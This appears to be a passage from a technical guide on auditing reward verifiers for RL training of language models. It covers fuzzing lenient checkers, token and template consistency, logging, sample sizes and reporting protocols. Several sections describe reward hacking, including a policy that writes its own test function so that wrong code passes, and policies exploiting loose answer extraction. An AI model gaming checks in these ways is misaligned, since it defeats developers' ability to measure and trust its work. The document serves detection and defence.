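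Scoring programs often reject reference answers. Xin cites a standard evaluation program that accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a language model wrote a separate verifier for each theorem, and 98% of the stored counterexamples earned a positive reward. If a reference answer fails, a policy that writes exactly that answer receives no reward, so the developer should repair the parser or drop the problem.

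For programming tasks, the equivalent is to run the reference solution against the tests. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which a language model wrote replacement tests for weak test suites. In 61.9% of cases, the new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

A reference answer can pass this test and still be wrong, because a wrong answer also matches itself. A good way to find wrong references is to check problems where most rollouts agree on a different answer.

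### Rewrites with a known verdict

The next test applies rewrites like those in Xin's audit to the references that passed. A starting set can target the faults described earlier:

| Reference | Should pass | Should fail |
|---|---|---|
| `72` | `72.` and `72.0` | `73` and `7.2` |
| `10000` | `10,000` | `10001` |
| `\frac{1}{2}` | `0.5` and `\dfrac{1}{2}` | `\frac{2}{1}` |
| `2a + b` | `b + 2a` | `2 + b` |
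| `(1, 2]` | `(1,2]` | `[1, 2]` |

The developer must decide in advance whether units, boxes and unreduced fractions are acceptable. Xin ran each comparison in a separate process with a five-second limit, which keeps one crash from stopping the audit and makes crashes easy to count separately from rejections. The developer should keep the results separate for each rewrite and each size of number, because an average can hide a fault such as the tolerance threshold at 10,000.

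*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) applies the same idea to rewards with more than two values. It builds probe texts whose true reward is known, from faithful explanations to ones that cite only irrelevant material. It then measures the average gap between the verifier's reward and the true reward, and the selection error, which is the probability that the verifier gives the worse of two texts a higher reward, with ties counting one half. Selection error is more relevant to GRPO because the group-relative advantage cancels any constant added to every reward. For example, a verifier that adds 0.2 to every reward has a gap of 0.2 but no selection error.

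### Token IDs and chat templates

The token tests need rollouts from the starting policy, sampled with the same settings as in training. The developer decodes each completion, encodes the text again and compares the new IDs with the originals. When Dong and Qin did this, they turned off the decoder's option to tidy spaces and excluded completions that stopped in the middle of a character or spelled out a special token in ordinary tokens. A developer should count the excluded completions too, because they can cause the truncation and stop-token errors described earlier.

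Tests should count affected rollouts and changed tokens separately, since many rollouts can each contain only one or two changes. If the trainer is supposed to use stored IDs, a more direct test is to compare the IDs it receives with the sampler's log and stop the run if any differ. It is also worth decoding only the tokens that the loss mask selects, to check that the text contains everything the policy wrote and none of the tool output.

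For multi-turn tasks, the developer renders a conversation one message at a time and checks that each token sequence begins with the previous one. Hugging Face's short test covers only a single tool result after a message that contains a tool call but no text, and real rollouts are more varied. A test conversation must include reasoning followed by a user message to catch templates, such as Qwen3's, that delete old reasoning.

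The verl framework automates part of this. According to verl's *Multi-turn Rollout Support*, each worker replays a few fixed conversations before the first rollout and compares every turn boundary with a rendering of the whole conversation. This catches faults that cause no runtime error, such as a missing newline after the end-of-turn token. By default, any boundary difference stops the run, while a looser setting only warns about differences in whitespace.

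If the only difference is in earlier turns, verl logs a warning and continues, because it is designed to keep reasoning text that the template would delete. The test can therefore pass even though the product will later give the model a different history from the one it had in training.

### A lenient and a strict verifier on the same completions

The last test before training is to score a few thousand of the policy's completions with two verifiers, one strict and one lenient. If only the lenient verifier accepts a completion, either the strict one failed to recognise a valid format or the lenient one accepted a wrong answer, and someone has to read the completion to find out which. If only the strict verifier accepts it, there is probably a bug, such as swapped arguments.

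Agreement between verifiers is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) scored 24,998 groups of eight completions with four rule-based verifiers, from exact string matching to a flexible numerical comparison. The mean reward ranged only from 0.247 to 0.263 across the verifiers, and any two verifiers gave different signs for an advantage in at most 0.83% of groups.

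Human labels for 5,556 of the completions gave different results for some kinds of answer. When the answer ended in a full stop, no verifier, including a language model trained as a judge, was right more than 86.7% of the time. The sample deliberately included many disagreements and unusual answers, so this figure doesn't estimate accuracy on ordinary rollouts. But it shows why a sample for human review should include completions that every verifier accepted and ones that every verifier rejected, as Xin's did.

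A verifier's verdicts are usually easier to judge than its code. *Counterexample Generation* audited verdicts because its verifiers relied on shortcuts that were incomplete in theory but correct on the cases that arose. A specialist checked 177 of the policy's outputs and confirmed 99 of the verifiers' 101 acceptances and 74 of their 76 rejections.

The same approach works for test suites. Gupta and Joshi report that in Zhang's study of leaky Python tests, 16 samples per task were enough to predict which tests would reward wrong programs. Repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the false positives.

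### Ray's fuzzing study

Fuzzing means testing a program with many deliberately awkward inputs. In June 2026, Ray applied it to verifiers. Ray wrote a faulty and a strict checker for each of three kinds of task, then ran both on the same generated completions. The rates are averages over ten runs:

| Task | Faults in the lenient checker | Wrong completions accepted | Accepted by strict checker |
|---|---|---|---|
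| Mathematics | Takes the first number anywhere, needs no marker, ignores contradictory final answers, has a loose tolerance | 0.832 | 0 |
| JSON tool calls | Checks only for required keys, ignores wrong names and values, allows extra or duplicate keys, reads JSON from prose | 0.869 | 0 |
| Code | Runs only visible tests, accepts printed answers, has no time limit | 0.557 | 0 |

Ray then added the missing checks one at a time and counted the wrong completions that still passed:

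- In mathematics, 100 of 120 passed at first. Requiring a final-answer marker left 28, checking for contradictions still left 28, and a tighter tolerance left none.
- In JSON, 437 of 500 passed at first. Checking the tool name left 374, checking argument values left 187, rejecting extra fields left 124, rejecting duplicate keys left 62, and requiring an exact JSON object left none.
- In code, 55 of 100 passed at first. Ignoring printed output left 26 and hidden tests left none, so the checks for function names and time limits had nothing left to remove.

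These counts don't show which checks matter most. The contradiction check might have removed some cases if it had run before the marker check. Ray lists eight ways of corrupting a call, and the reductions in JSON are all close to multiples of 62.5, an eighth of the 500 cases. The size of each reduction therefore seems to depend on how many kinds of corruption a check covers, not on how often a model would make those mistakes.

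Ray also tested whether methods guided by reward feedback would find the faults. One method, template search, repeatedly kept and altered the completion templates that scored best. With the faulty mathematics checker, it reached a mean reward of 0.967, although the strict checker accepted only 15.4% of the same completions. With the strict checker as the reward, the mean reward and the strict checker's acceptance rate were both 0.762.

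In a separate test on a fixed set of templates, a search found an exploit of the JSON checker within two queries in 98 of 100 trials. The checker accepts 87% of the JSON fuzzing cases, so two random draws from those cases would succeed about as often. The search was probably fast because exploits were common among the templates.

The tasks were small, such as scheduling an event or reversing a string, and Ray planted the faults. The search methods chose among templates, and Ray trained no language model. The study therefore doesn't show whether a real policy would find these faults, or how soon, but it does show that a developer can find them in advance on an ordinary computer without a GPU.

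### Strict verifiers that read few formats

Ray also ran existing open-source verifiers on some of the cases. On the mathematics set, Math-Verify accepted all 40 correct completions and 10 of the 60 wrong ones. Those 10 were all of the set's partial answers, which give the correct value in the prose without a final-answer marker. They count as wrong only because Ray's contract requires a marker. Math-Verify's rules don't, so the result shows a mismatch between two specifications more than a bug.

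A stricter verifier based on SymPy accepted none of the 60 wrong completions. Ray's coverage figures show how it achieved this:

| Outcome | Math-Verify | SymPy verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong, accepted | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong, read and rejected | 40 | 36 |
| Wrong, could not be read | 10 | 24 |

The SymPy verifier rejected many wrong answers only because it couldn't read them. Math-Verify rejected more of the wrong answers by comparing them with the reference answer. No correct answer failed for being unreadable here, since the SymPy verifier could read all 40 correct completions, but it would have rejected a correct answer written in one of the formats it couldn't read.

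In a more extreme case, the jsonschema library accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. Ray's main JSON and code tests contained no correct completions, so the zeros for their strict checkers don't show whether those checkers would also reject correct tool calls or programs. In a separate test of 20 programs, however, the strict code checker accepted all four correct ones.

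A test set needs correct completions in every format the policy might plausibly use. The results should include the false negative rate and coverage as well as the false positive rate.

### What to log during training

Tests on the untrained policy can become outdated as training changes its outputs. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that had no reference answers and rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. They suspect that verifiers with reference answers also get worse as the policy changes, but nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

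The reward curve alone can't reveal the problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained small neural policies on a simplified task and found that acceptance could keep rising while correctness fell. The paper also constructed cases in which the same training record was consistent with different histories of correctness. Telling those histories apart requires information from outside the record, such as an audit.

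The most useful extra records for each rollout are:

- how generation ended: the end token, a stop string or the length limit
- whether the extractor found an answer, and which of its rules found it
- the verdict: accepted, rejected, timed out, crashed, or unable to parse the answer or the reference
- the layout, such as a box, an "Answer:" line or plain prose
- the number of malformed tool calls and the number of tool failures
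- the extracted answer and the reference, as the comparison function received them

These records help locate faults. If timeouts suddenly rise across all answer types, the likely cause is an overloaded machine or a software change. If parsing failures rise slowly for one layout, the policy is probably learning to use that layout more often. A count of the most common opening lines would also have revealed the policy from the previous section that gave almost the same short reply to every problem.

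The developer also needs to score a sample of completions with a better verifier, such as a longer test suite, a large judge that reads the whole completion, or a person. This sample should use the same prompts throughout training, because otherwise an easier batch would look like progress.

### Telling a formatting gain from a real one

Suppose the logs contain the following figures. The last column comes from a better verifier, which reads 300 completions at each step and doesn't require any particular layout:

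| Step | No answer extracted | Mean reward | Correct according to the better verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 6% | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 4% | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 1,500 | 1% | 0.80 | 0.55 |

During the first 100 steps, the reward doubles but correctness barely moves. The policy already solved half the problems and learned to put its answers where the extractor could find them. Between steps 100 and 1,000, the reward rises by 0.12 and correctness by 0.11, so most of this gain comes from solving more problems.

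By step 1,500, the ordinary verifier accepts 80% of completions, but only 55% are correct. At least 25% of all completions are therefore wrong but still earn the reward. The developer should stop the run and read some of these. The extraction log alone would not have shown the problem, because extraction failures fell throughout.

With 300 completions per step, each figure in the last column has a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The fall from 0.62 to 0.55 could therefore be due to chance, but the difference between 0.80 and 0.55 is far too large.

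### How many completions to check

If a sample of 300 wrong answers contains none that the verifier accepted, the false positive rate could still be about 1%. With a true rate of 1%, the probability of seeing no failures is

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

If a test of n independent cases produces no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. A training run with 64 problems per step, eight rollouts per problem and 500 steps produces 256,000 completions. If half of them are wrong, a false positive rate of 1% means 1,280 false rewards. These may be harmless if the errors are scattered, but not if they share a feature the policy can learn.

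The 3/n rule assumes independent cases, and completions for the same prompt tend to fail together. In Xin's data, the correlation between verifier errors within a group was 0.53, so eight completions carried about as much information as

8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.70

independent ones. If the 300 completions come from full groups of eight with the same correlation, they count as only about 64, and the upper limit rises from 1% to nearly 5%. Sampling one completion from each of 300 prompts avoids this loss.

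An audit that samples accepted and rejected completions separately must also be corrected for the verifier's acceptance rate before it gives error rates. In *Counterexample Generation*, 2 of the 101 accepted outputs were wrong. The paper calls this a false-accept rate of 2.0%, but the false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepted 60% of all outputs, the audit would imply a false positive rate of about 3%. If it accepted 90%, the rate would be about 15%, because there would be far fewer wrong outputs.

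### Using better checks to correct rewards

A developer can also use the better verifier to change rewards during training. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how to choose which completions to check this way. In one experiment, the policy had learned to get wrong code accepted on programming problems by writing its own test function. About a quarter of its completions did this at the start. A stronger verifier could check a third of the accepted completions.

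Li and colleagues checked the groups with the fewest passing completions first, because a false positive has the largest advantage there. An ordinary pass earned 3.5, an ordinary failure earned 0.5, and a completion that failed the stronger check received −2.5. This reduced cheating to near zero within about ten steps in all three runs. When they checked groups in random order with the same penalty, 36% to 52% of completions cheated late in training, and they needed about twice as many checks.

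The size of the penalty also mattered. When cheating completions received an ordinary failure reward, choosing the groups with the fewest passes worked no better than choosing groups at random. The method relies on the stronger verifier being right, since a false negative from that verifier would heavily penalise a correct answer.

Checking groups with few passes can't replace the random sample for measuring error rates. These groups tend to come from harder problems, where a larger share of accepted answers may be wrong, so they would probably overstate the verifier's error rate. A developer who checks them should also keep a small random sample just for measurement.

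### What to report

Gupta and Joshi's review of 58 studies, published in October 2026, ends with a protocol for reporting such results. These are its main items for training with reference answers:

| Part of the study | What to report |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Name, version, extraction settings and coverage, with the evaluation grader listed separately |
| Verifier errors | False positive and false negative rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training; the rate of invalid responses; attacks on any model judge |
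| Training | Oracle reward beside training reward; final and best checkpoints; results for several seeds or their variance |
| Evaluation | More than one model family; random-reward and format-reward baselines; benchmarks newer than the model |
| Data | Audited reference answers; published verdicts and code |

Error rates matter at both the start and the end of training because false negative and false positive rates can move in opposite directions. A policy may learn the required layout, which lowers the false negative rate, and later find an exploit, which raises the false positive rate. An average over the whole run could hide both changes.

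Gupta and Joshi ask for more than one model family because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. They also advise against treating entropy as a sign of healthy training. Publishing the verdicts helps other researchers find errors, and publishing the completions too lets anyone rescore them with a different extractor.

The protocol covers the verifier but not the token path. A study of an agent should also state whether the trainer used the sampled IDs and, if it re-encoded text, what share of rollouts and tokens changed. It should give the chat template version, the rule for truncated completions, and whether the trainer averaged rewards over rollouts or over the samples it split them into.
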